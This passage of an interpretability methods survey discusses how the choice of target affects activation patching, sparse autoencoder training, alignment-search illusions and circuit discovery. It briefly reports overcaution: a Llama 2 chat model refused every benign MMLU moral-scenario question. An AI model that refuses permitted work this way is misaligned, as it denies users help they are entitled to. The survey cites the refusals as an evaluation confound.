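*What's the plan?* (2026) tests whether the earlier words in a line lead up to the rhyme. For the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the test removes "trick" and the first line of the couplet, then has the model complete what is left. If the model chose the earlier words to lead up to "trick", they should make "trick" more likely than the words of a line written for a different rhyme would. This test can distinguish two activations that both produce the correct rhyme if only one of them leads the model to prepare for it.

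## Taking task performance as the target

When the target is task performance, a scoring rule turns each generated text into a number or a label. Two activations have the same effect if they lead to the same scores. The rule could mark an answer right or wrong, label a reply as a refusal, take a rating from a judge (often another language model), or assign a utility, a number for how much someone values the outcome. Texts that differ only in ways the rule ignores get the same score, so a very large set of activations can count as having the same effect.

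### What a scoring rule merges

Suppose a prompt asks for 7 times 8. The table shows how three scoring rules treat four possible replies.

| Reply | Last number is 56 | Whole reply is "56" | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Seven eights are 56 | 1 | 0 | No |
| It is 54 | 0 | 0 | No |
| I can't answer that | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The first rule merges the two differently worded correct answers, while the second separates them. Both rules merge a mistake with a refusal, which can matter in practice. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused every question about moral scenarios in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its score of zero on these questions does not show whether it knew the answers.

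The number of classes also depends on whether the experimenter compares scores question by question or only on average. With greedy decoding and 100 questions marked right or wrong, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of results but only 101 possible averages. If the model samples its replies, the target for each question is the probability of a correct answer. This is a real number, so exact agreement imposes one equation per question, as it does for a logit difference.

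With graded scores, the experimenter must also choose between the expected score and the whole distribution of scores. A reply that a judge always rates 5 has the same expected score as one that the judge rates 1 or 9 with equal probability. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides the range of total reward into K bins and groups situations by the whole distribution of the total reward that follows. The paper proves that knowing a situation's group is enough to determine its expected reward to within 1/K of the range. On a scale from 0 to 100, 20 bins would determine it to within 5 points.

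### Grouping by expected utility

Kinney and Watson proposed a version of causal feature learning for agents who want to maximise their expected utility. In their smoking example, the original method separates Marlboro smokers from other smokers. The agent in the example gets some enjoyment from smoking but also wants a long life. Weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability gives an expected utility of about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking another brand.

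Two choices are in the same class if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. Not smoking therefore forms one class, and the two kinds of smoking form the other.

Their second complaint is that the original method merges outcomes the agent values differently. In the example, it merges dying before 50 with dying after 90 because each choice makes the two equally likely. But if the agent smokes Marlboro, the first has a utility of −950 and the second 2,150. Kinney and Watson merge outcomes only when the agent values them equally under every choice.

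Their rule for choices never produces more than two classes, because it discards how much worse the other choices are. This suits an agent who only needs to find the best choice, but not an experimenter who wants to know which patches do the most damage. Kinney and Watson's algorithm keeps more detail because it clusters choices by their expected utility. They tested it on simulated data with four possible causes:

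| Cause | Expected utility | Other cause with the same distribution of effects |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.25 | None |
| −1 | 4.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.50 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | None |

The original method merges −1 with 1, while the utility-based algorithm separates them and merges −2 with 2. Neither grouping refines the other. The refinement rule doesn't apply here because the utilities depend on the cause as well as the effect. The effect −2 has a utility of 8 when the cause is −1 and 5 when the cause is 1. The same could happen with activations if the score included a penalty for the size of the patch. The rule still holds for scores that depend only on the prompt and the generated text.

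Kinney and Watson also reanalysed 13,140 weeks of wind and sea-temperature data from the Pacific. The original method had found four wind patterns with different effects on the water temperature. They gave their algorithm a utility function that strongly favoured temperatures near 26°C and set it to produce four clusters. It found only one distinctive pattern, a strong westerly wind along the equator, which is associated with El Niño.

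One objection is that such an algorithm only reflects the interests someone built into it. Kinney and Watson reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. For activations, a more limited reply is enough. The experimenter chooses the score, but which activations lead to the same score is still a fact about the network.

### From the whole model to the best action

Reinforcement learning research has studied how much a grouping can discard before it stops being useful. The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of an action is the expected total reward if the agent takes it and then follows the policy. For a language model, the state could be the text so far, the action the next token, and the reward the final score.

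Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five ways to group states, from finest to coarsest:

| What merged states have in common | What each step gives up |
|---|---|
| The rewards for each action and the chances of reaching each group of states | – |
| The value of each action under every policy | When the rewards arrive and which states come next |
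| The value of each action under the best policy | How well the agent would do if it later played badly |
| The best action and its value | What it would cost to choose another action |
| The best action | How good the state is |

Suppose two actions have values 0 and 5 in one state and 3 and 5 in another. The second action is best in both states and has the same value, so the fourth grouping can merge the states. The third can't, because choosing the wrong action lowers the value by 5 in one state and by only 2 in the other. If the values are instead 0 and 2 in one state and 0 and 5 in the other, only the last grouping can merge the states.

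One option in between is to keep only the differences between action values, as *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) does. This method can merge a state whose two actions have values 4 and 7 with one whose actions have values 0 and 3, because the second action is better by 3 in both.

Grouping states by their best action alone can lead to bad plans. Suppose an agent can go to a state worth 5 with no immediate reward, or to a state worth 2 with an immediate reward of 1. The first choice is better, with a total of 5 rather than 3. But if the two states have the same best action, this grouping merges them. Both choices then seem to lead to the same state, so the agent takes the immediate reward.

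Walsh, Li and Littman summarise the consequences for planning and learning in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Planning with any of the first four groupings gives a policy that is optimal in the original problem, but planning with the last may not. Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, is reliable with the first three. With the fourth, its estimates may never settle, although the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal. With the last, it can settle on the wrong actions.

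Their example is a grid world whose states have a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Preserving all the optimal action values requires X, Y and the colour, because one action has a larger penalty at higher colour values. The best action and its value depend only on X and Y. The best action alone depends only on X, but an agent that plans using only X finds a worse policy.

The coarsest grouping is enough to store a known solution. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that grouping states by their best action loses no reward if the agent follows the original optimal policy. Similarly, knowing that two activations have the same best next token is enough to choose that token, but not to tell which activation is more likely to lead to a correct answer.

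Exactly equal values are rare, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, group states that are only similar and bound how much reward this can lose. Researchers still have to choose what to preserve. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) groups states relative to a chosen property and notes that no automated method can be expected to work for every problem regardless of the property.

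### When the first token and the answer disagree

Two activations can be in the same next-token class but different task classes, or the reverse, as in the earlier example with sums. Evidence from trained models suggests this is common, because a model's first token often predicts its answer poorly.

Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token and take the most probable as the model's answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues compared this answer with the one in the model's written response. On survey questions, when the instruction only asked the model to select an option, the two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2. A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), reported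 a mismatch of 56.8% for Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by text.

These models are now old, and some of the mismatch came from refusals or from openings such as "Sure". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler problem, in which the first token matches a valid option but isn't meant as the answer. In a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", "A" is only an article. Two activations could therefore both make "A" the most likely first token yet lead to different answers.

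Their remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and measure the next token. This raised Gemma 2 9B's measured accuracy on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 63.1% to 68.4%. However, the added phrase changes the context, so two activations that give the same answer after it might give different answers if the model wrote its own opening, especially if it would normally reason before answering.

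The problem persists. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would answer that question correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Qwen3-4B usually began by answering the quoted question. Its most likely first token was a letter in 118 of 120 cases, and the median total probability of the five numbers was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

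A program that compares only the five numbers would still return a forecast, because it rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Guo and colleagues tested such forecasts on three Qwen3 models using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher forecast than an incorrect one. The average AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. It rose to 0.62 when they began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". An experimenter can detect this problem without the right answers by checking the total probability of the permitted options before rescaling.

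Conversely, very different first tokens sometimes lead to equally good answers. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, ranked the possible first tokens of a reply by probability, then forced the model to begin with each of the top 20 and let it write the rest normally. This measures the value of each opening under the model's own policy.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B assigned its top opening an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 3 in 10 million. Its accuracy was 96.66% with the top opening and 96.63% with the twentieth. If a patch made the model certain to use an opening with a probability of 3 in 10 million, the KL divergence from the patched to the original next-token distribution would be about 15 nats. The patch would therefore count as a huge change under a next-token target,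 while average accuracy might hardly move. The comparison is inexact because Kim and No forced tokens rather than patching activations, and a patch could also affect later tokens directly.

The result also depends on the model. Before instruction tuning, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy fell from 70.0% with its top opening to 55.3% with its twentieth. Kim and No also report eight other combinations of a model and a problem set, where accuracy fell by 2.2 to 6.3 points.

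### Correctness and reasoning length

Openings that lead to equally accurate answers can still affect the rest of the text very differently. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in *Beyond the Opening*. These models reason for longer when they begin with "Okay" or "Alright" than when they begin with "To" or "First". The researchers took the first 50 to 200 tokens of a model's reasoning, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue.

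The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with the first 50 tokens kept. MATH-500 is a harder set of mathematics problems than GSM8K.

| Test | Original opening | New opening | Remaining tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Okay or Alright | First | 1,139 → 307 | 95.0% → 94.4% |
| GSM8K | To or First | Okay | 120 → 181 | 92.0% → 92.9% |
| MATH-500 | Okay or Alright | First | 2,960 → 1,652 | 88.3% → 87.1% |
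| MATH-500 | To or First | Okay | 333 → 1,786 | 75.8% → 86.4% |

If the target is the average number of remaining tokens, the two openings are in different classes in every row. If it is average accuracy with a tolerance of 2 points, they are equivalent in the first three rows but not in the last. The swap in the last row raised accuracy by about 11 to 20 points across the three models, with either "Okay" or "Alright".

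The two MATH-500 rows use the same questions but different text after the first token. Changing the opening matters much more when the rest of the prefix comes from a short chain of reasoning, so whether two openings are equivalent depends on the text that follows them as well as on the question.

Liu and colleagues also traced how the first token can affect the length of the text that follows. They changed that token, kept the later text fixed, and compared the next-token distributions at each position. The 10% of positions that changed most accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. Blocking attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions reduced the gap in length by 51% to 96%.

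We can combine correctness and length into one utility, for example by adding 1 for a correct answer and subtracting 0.0001 for each token. In the first row of the table, changing the opening to "First" raises the expected utility from 0.836 to 0.913, even though accuracy falls slightly. In the last row, changing it to "Okay" lowers the expected utility from 0.725 to 0.685, because the penalty for the extra reasoning tokens is larger than the gain from higher accuracy.

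### Problems with scores

A class based on average performance depends on which questions are in the test. In the table, replacing a short opening with "Okay" raises accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 10.6 points on MATH-500. On a test with 90% GSM8K questions and 10% MATH-500 questions, the average gain would be 1.9 points. With the proportions reversed, it would be 9.6. With a tolerance of 5 points, the openings would be equivalent on the first test but not on the second.

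The score also depends on the method used to read the model's answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues tested several ways to extract the chosen option from a model's reply to a survey question. String matching was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B with no training on this task was right 35% of the time, or 72% when given four examples, and a version trained on 1,000 examples reached 99%. Random errors make the effects of two activations look more alike than they are. For example, if a judge marks 28% of right answers as wrong and 28% of wrong answers as right, a true accuracy difference of 10 points shrinks to 4.4.

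Newer models can be much better judges. Guo and colleagues asked Grok 4.6 whether each reply had carried out a particular instruction, and it agreed with three human readers on all 99 replies on which the humans were unanimous. But the program can misread even a good judge's verdict. In OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, 27 of the 131 configurations for language-model judges quote a question with lettered options and then take the judge's first A or B as its verdict, though that letter may be an answer to the quoted question.

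Easy tests can also hide differences, because a model's scores vary little when it gets nearly everything right. The tuned Gemma model's openings might have different effects on harder questions. Small changes in a near-perfect score can also matter more than they seem to. In Kim and No's experiment, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell only 6.3 points, from 96.4% with its top opening to 90.1% with its twentieth, but its error rate almost tripled.

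Finally, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as with the XOR gate. On MMLU, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 53.6% when graded by its text answers and 53.2% when graded by its first token, but the two methods gave different answers to 10.2% of the questions. A patch could similarly leave the average unchanged by correcting some answers and spoiling as many others. Comparing the scores on each question would reveal these changes, but would miss cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

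## How the target changes the features and circuits that are found

The target affects which steps appear in a high-level model of a network, which features a dictionary contains and which connections a circuit search keeps. In one common case, using the final output as the target leaves the high-level model with no steps between input and output.

### How a fixed output target removes the steps

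Suppose a network has three layers, with h₂ = f₁(h₁), h₃ = f₂(h₂) and output y = f₃(h₃). Let Fₖ(hₖ) be the output that the network computes from layer k onwards. At each layer, we group the whole-layer states that lead to the same output and label each group with that output. The label is a macro-variable, Zₖ = Fₖ(hₖ).

Computing the output from layer 1 means computing layer 2 and then continuing from there, so

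Z₁ = F₁(h₁) = F₂(f₁(h₁)) = F₂(h₂) = Z₂.

The same argument gives Z₂ = Z₃ = y. In the high-level model, the input therefore determines Z₁, and every later variable copies the one before it. This happens whatever the network computes and however many layers it has. Comparing full distributions instead of top tokens lets the variables take more values, but each later one still copies the one before it.

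The chain of copies also passes any test that swaps whole layers. Copying a layer's complete state from one run into another always produces the first run's output, even in an untrained network, so Qasim and colleagues found zero divergence at every layer. We therefore can't learn how the network reaches its answer from a perfect score on such a test.

If we drop the copies from the chain, only the input and output remain. Geiger and colleagues use this two-variable chain to represent behavioural evaluation, which compares models by their outputs alone. Their example is LIME, a method that explains a complex model by fitting a simpler one, such as a decision tree, to its behaviour near a chosen input. LIME measures fidelity as the average distance between the two models' outputs on nearby inputs, so fidelity doesn't depend on whether the tree's internal steps match anything inside the complex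 model. Two networks with the same behaviour but different mechanisms would get the same explanation.

In the same framework, a claim about a circuit needs only three variables: the input, the output, and whether the experimenter has cut all the connections outside the circuit. The claim is that the behaviour stays the same when those connections are cut. This describes the behaviour and where it is produced, but not what the circuit's components compute.

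### Recovering the steps

One way to recover the steps is to group the states of part of a layer while the rest of the layer varies. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives four shapes, each of one of three kinds. The network checks whether the first two shapes match and whether the last two match, then outputs True if the two answers agree. Two squares followed by two triangles give True, and so do two mismatched pairs.

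In the network's first hidden layer, four neurons compare the first pair and four others compare the second. The table shows how the 81 possible inputs divide when the target is the final answer.

| States grouped | Classes | Inputs in each class |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | True, False | 45, 36 |
| Four neurons for the first pair | Match, differ | 27, 54 |
| Four neurons for the second pair | Match, differ | 27, 54 |

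Grouping the whole layer gives only the final answer. Grouping each half separately gives the two intermediate answers, because the other half serves as context. For example, if the second half holds a matching pair, the output is True when the first pair matches and False when it doesn't.

We can also use an intermediate target. If the target is the pair of intermediate answers, the whole layer has four classes, with 9, 18, 18 and 36 inputs. But the intermediate target must not be derived from the final output. If we group layer 2 by the output and then group layer 1 by the resulting classes of layer 2, we get Z₁ = Z₂ again.

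The experimenter can also write down an algorithm, say which part of the network holds each of its variables, and test this by swapping the activations of those parts between runs. This test can fail, unlike the test of whole layers. In the shapes example, the network and the algorithm agreed under every swap, including all 81³ (531,441) combinations in which the two halves come from two other inputs.

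That result is unsurprising, because Geiger and colleagues set the weights by hand to implement the algorithm. In a trained network, single neurons rarely correspond to single variables, so researchers look for directions in activation space that do. They can learn a rotation of the hidden vector under which the algorithm fits, or build a dictionary of directions without assuming any algorithm.

### Training a dictionary on different targets

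A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which gives each feature a strength of zero or more. Its decoder multiplies each feature by its strength, then adds the results and a constant vector. A penalty on the strengths during training keeps most of them at zero.

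The approximation has to match the original activation in some respect, and this is where the choice of target comes in. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small with three different targets:

- Local: the squared distance between the activation and its approximation.
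- Output: the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with the approximation and with the original activation.
- Output and later layers: the same divergence, plus the squared distance between the activations that the two runs produce at every later layer.

The last two are versions of end-to-end training, in which the approximation replaces the activation and passes through the rest of the frozen model. Each dictionary started with 46,080 features, 60 for each dimension of the residual stream, and was trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens.

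Braun and colleagues then compared three dictionaries for layer 6 that preserved the model's performance about equally well. The loss in the table is the model's average next-token cross-entropy, which is 3.139 without a dictionary. A feature counts as live if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| Training target | Active features per token | Live features | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
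| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output target needed only 40% as many active features as the local target for the same increase in loss. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results. At layer 6, with about 40 active features per token, the loss rose by 0.228 for the local target and 0.099 for the output target. Giving the local dictionary more features or twice as much training data made no noticeable difference.

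The comparison somewhat favours the output target, because its training objective is close to the measure of success. Braun and colleagues defend this by arguing that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible.

The output-only dictionary preserved the model's predictions as well as the local dictionary did, but it reproduced the activations at every later layer much less accurately, so the model may have reached similar outputs through different computations. When Braun and colleagues retrained the output-only dictionary from a different random starting point, they also got quite different features, whereas the other two targets gave similar features each time.

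The output target may have both weaknesses because more approximations satisfy it. An error in a direction that barely affects the output adds almost nothing to the loss under this target, but under the local target it adds as much as any other error of the same size. Training can therefore produce many different dictionaries that preserve the output equally well. Adding the later layers to the target rules out many of these. The resulting dictionary matched the later layers nearly as well as the local dictionary did, and still used only about half as many active features.

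Braun and colleagues tested how interpretable the features were by having one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict when the feature would be active. Among dictionaries with similar increases in loss, the features trained on the output and later layers scored higher than the local ones at layers 2 and 6, and about the same at layer 10. The main drawback is that end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

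#### Short fine-tuning

Dictionaries may gain much of the benefit without being trained end-to-end from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained dictionaries on local reconstruction and added the KL divergence to the objective only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the increase in loss by 20% to 50%. In Gemma-2-2B, this method matched or beat full end-to-end training when 40 or more features were active per token, but did worse with 20.

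Several other adjustments gave similar gains, and combining them added little. Even a rank-2 correction to the dictionary gave more than half of the benefit with very few parameters. Karvonen takes this as a sign that locally trained dictionaries share an error that is easy to correct. If so, the gap in loss between two targets can exaggerate how much their features differ.

Karvonen's end-to-end baseline kept local reconstruction in its objective throughout training, so these results don't show that short fine-tuning would reproduce the features of an output-only dictionary. Training on KL divergence alone tends to make reconstruction worse, because several paths through the model can lead to the same output. Lower loss also did not always make the features more useful. In ReLU dictionaries, fine-tuning made single features better at detecting known concepts but made it harder to remove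 an unwanted correlation from a classifier by deleting features.

#### Structure that the model does not use

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error without having found the features the model uses, because activations also carry structure from the data. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a certain curve but processes them independently. Its activations will also trace a curve, and a local dictionary may use many features to describe it, even though no later computation depends on it. Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small that had little effect on the output. The local dictionary represented it faithfully, but the one trained on the output and later layers did not.

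A sparsity penalty can also combine features that the model uses separately. Suppose objects are red or blue and square or round, and later layers use colour and shape independently. A dictionary with one feature for each of the four combinations needs one active feature per object, while a dictionary with separate features for colour and shape needs two, so the penalty favours the combinations.

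Changing the target does not necessarily solve this problem. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly and so give the same outputs, and the penalty still favours the combinations. An output target helps if later layers ignore shape altogether, because the dictionary can then leave shape out.

### Matching the output by a route the model does not use

A test of a stated algorithm can also match the model's output in a misleading way. The usual method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a direction in the space of activations that appears to hold one of the algorithm's variables. If v is a unit vector in this direction, patching from activation a into activation b gives

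b + (v·a − v·b)v.

The search adjusts v until such patches produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can succeed without finding a variable that the model uses. Let u be a direction that differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output. Let w be a perpendicular direction that can change the output but has the same value for both prompts. If v = (u + w)/√2, then patching along v moves the activation along w by

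(u·a − u·b)/2.

The inert gender neuron described earlier could appear to control the verb in this way, with the neuron as u and the number direction as w. In ordinary runs on these prompts, u has no effect and w does not vary, so the patch creates a pathway that the model was not using.

The hidden layer of an MLP has many candidates for u. In GPT-2 small, a matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. In a task where the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. To test such a direction, they removed the part in the matrix's null space and checked whether patching along the rest still worked. They don't reject patching along directions altogether,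 because they also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments confirmed.

#### The dispute over null spaces

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that it is normal for a direction to overlap with a null space. Ordinary inputs make activations vary in many directions, and nothing in training requires those directions to be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix. A direction that the model uses can therefore have a component that has no effect.

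Their main example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden values are (x, 0, x) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the third hidden value carries the signal. Patching that value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of this direction outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along it raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject a direction that both sides accept.

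However, the 20% figure comes from using a vector shorter than 1 in a formula for unit vectors. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 makes the patch add (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden values. This raises the output from 1 to 5, and the direction passes the test. Rescaling therefore removes the gap in this example, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the gap larger. Their general point about geometry still holds.

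Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP directions produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly. They regard the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on changes in the logit difference instead of the top token.

#### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem does not depend on null spaces. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates inputs in some way with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Both directions can be active in ordinary runs, and the model may use them for different purposes.

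They prove that a linear map can join two such directions whenever the inputs are separated widely enough, even if nothing else connects the directions. Suppose the two groups of inputs are at least 2 units apart along the first direction, and changing any output requires a move of up to 4 units along the second. The map then has to double differences along the first direction as it transfers them to the second. It also doubles the differences within each group, and these must not change the output. If the input closest to changing its output is 0.5 units from the threshold, inputs in the same group can differ by at most 0.25 units along the first direction.

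One plausible algorithm for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B records whether the units digits add up to more than 9 and, if so, carries a 1. Sutter and colleagues looked for this carry variable by patching from problems without a carry, such as 18 + 11, into problems with one, such as 27 + 64. If the patch removes the carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Using rotations alone, they could not find a direction that did this reliably, but they succeeded after adding a linear map on just two coordinates.

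Two further tests suggest that the model does not use this feature. In the first, Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to different points in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other. For a genuine feature of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b, the two directions lined up. In the second test, deleting the subspace lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is weaker evidence, because self-repair could also explain the result.

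The map could even link the carry to changes other than 10, which no ordinary method of addition would need. Comparing the full next-token distribution might not reveal the problem, because 81 is a normal answer to other sums. Adding later layers to the target might not reveal it either, because the patched activation can resemble activations that the model ordinarily produces for other prompts.

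### Different circuits for the same target

Repeated searches with the same target can give different circuits, so when two targets lead to different circuits, the targets are not necessarily the cause. A study that compares targets first needs to measure how much the circuits vary between searches with the same target.

Some of the variation would remain even with a perfect search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR and tested every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Several algorithms also passed every swap test on the same network, and a single algorithm could pass in more than one part of it.

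*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the variation between searches in larger models. It used a copying task in which the model sees five random tokens, a sixth token, ten more tokens and then the first five again, and should predict the sixth. The tokens came from one of four bands, grouped by frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. Running three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

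Every search used the pruning algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, with the KL divergence at the final position as the target and a fixed pruning threshold for each model. Each of the three searches in a condition drew a fresh set of tokens. The table shows the overlap between pairs of circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The last column shows how much of the full circuits' accuracy remains when only the connections found in all five conditions are kept.

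| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy kept by strict core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

The overlap of 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B does not by itself show that the model handles rare and common tokens differently, because two searches in the same condition overlap by only 0.385. Across three such searches, just 21% to 27% of connections appeared every time. The circuits nevertheless performed almost equally well on one another's test data.

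The strict core makes the circuits look more different than they are. In the four larger models, keeping the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the model has several interchangeable routes, and that small differences in the data determine which routes the search keeps.

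They also took the connections found in only one condition and added them to the strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in the condition they came from and by 73 points in the others. These connections therefore help with copying in general, with little sign of specialisation for rare or common tokens. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers trained to use separate components for two rules, so the method can find specialisation when it exists.

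The pruning threshold and the search algorithm also affect which circuits are found. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three. A different, gradient-based algorithm produced circuits of the same size that overlapped with the originals by only 0.28 to 0.60. A comparison of targets should therefore use the same algorithm and threshold rule throughout, and repeat the search for each target. In Pythia-1.4B, an overlap of about 0.38 between the circuits for two targets would not be evidence that the targets made a difference.

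The way a study tests its circuits can have an even larger effect. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections the search selected and replaces the values on all the others with values from a corrupted prompt. Source-level evaluation, which is more common, keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected at least one of them. If the search selected one of a head's 50 outgoing connections, source-level evaluation would also keep the other 49.

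Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the strict core both ways. Source-level evaluation raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B (from about 12% to 97%). If a study used source-level evaluation to compare two targets, both circuits could score well even if one lacked most of the connections it needed.

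## Choosing a target for a question and testing the choice

The appropriate target depends on the study's question. After choosing a target, the experimenter can test whether the resulting classes of activations are valid.

### Is there a right target?

Philosophers have debated the similar problem of how much detail the description of a cause should contain. Their standard example is the bird described earlier, a pigeon that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet card, "the card was red" seems a better explanation than "the card was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. Stephen Yablo introduced the term proportionality for the idea that a cause should be no more detailed than its effect requires.

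*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) compares descriptions of a cause by how fully they show what the effect depends on. A variable that only separates scarlet from all other colours does badly because it leaves out that the pigeon also pecks at crimson. A variable with a value for every shade does as well as "red or not red", as long as a rule specifies which shades lead to pecking. Woodward's version therefore allows the coarser variable but doesn't require it.

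Effect classes are the coarsest variable that still captures everything the target depends on. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* connects this property to proportionality, which it describes as implicit in causal feature learning.

Proportionality doesn't tell us which target to choose, though. Woodward applies it only to "a fixed or pre-specified" effect. If the effect were how hard the pigeon pecks, scarlet and crimson might need separate values. Woodward accepts that the choice of effect partly reflects the investigator's interests, and thinks this is true of any theory of explanation.

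Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, similarly holds that a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon. In the earlier four-bit example, the path for *a* belongs to the mechanism for token 1, and the path for *b* belongs to the mechanism for passing the task. But naming the phenomenon may not be enough. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that mechanists' principles about causes, parts and levels are still "promissory notes".

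#### The objection from unrestricted variables

Even when the effect is fixed, proportionality may fail to pick out the right cause. Franklin-Hall (2014) raises this objection in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* against an earlier version of Woodward's account, which required a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. Suppose the cause variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the values match one-to-one, even though the variable leaves out every other colour.

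Requiring the variable to cover every possibility creates the opposite problem. The pigeon might also peck when someone offers it food or tickles its chin. The best variable would then be "a red card, food, tickling or anything else that causes pecking", which explains very little about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion.

Both problems can arise in patching. An experimenter who compares activations from just two prompts has the equivalent of the scarlet–cyan variable. The result may be true, but it doesn't cover other activations. McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* defends proportionality by requiring variables to be exhaustive and exclusive, so that their values cover all the possibilities and don't overlap. A partition of all activations meets both requirements by definition, although an experiment can test only some of its members.

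A class such as "activations that lead to a refusal" can be too broad, like the list of everything that causes pecking. A model might refuse because the request is harmful or because it can't open an attached file, and the class would include activations from both cases.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that replacing "scarlet or cyan" with "red or not red" only adds information, whereas moving from "red" to the longer list also loses some. The lost information is that changing only the card's colour would have prevented the peck. From the longer list, we learn only what would have happened with no red card, no food and no tickling.

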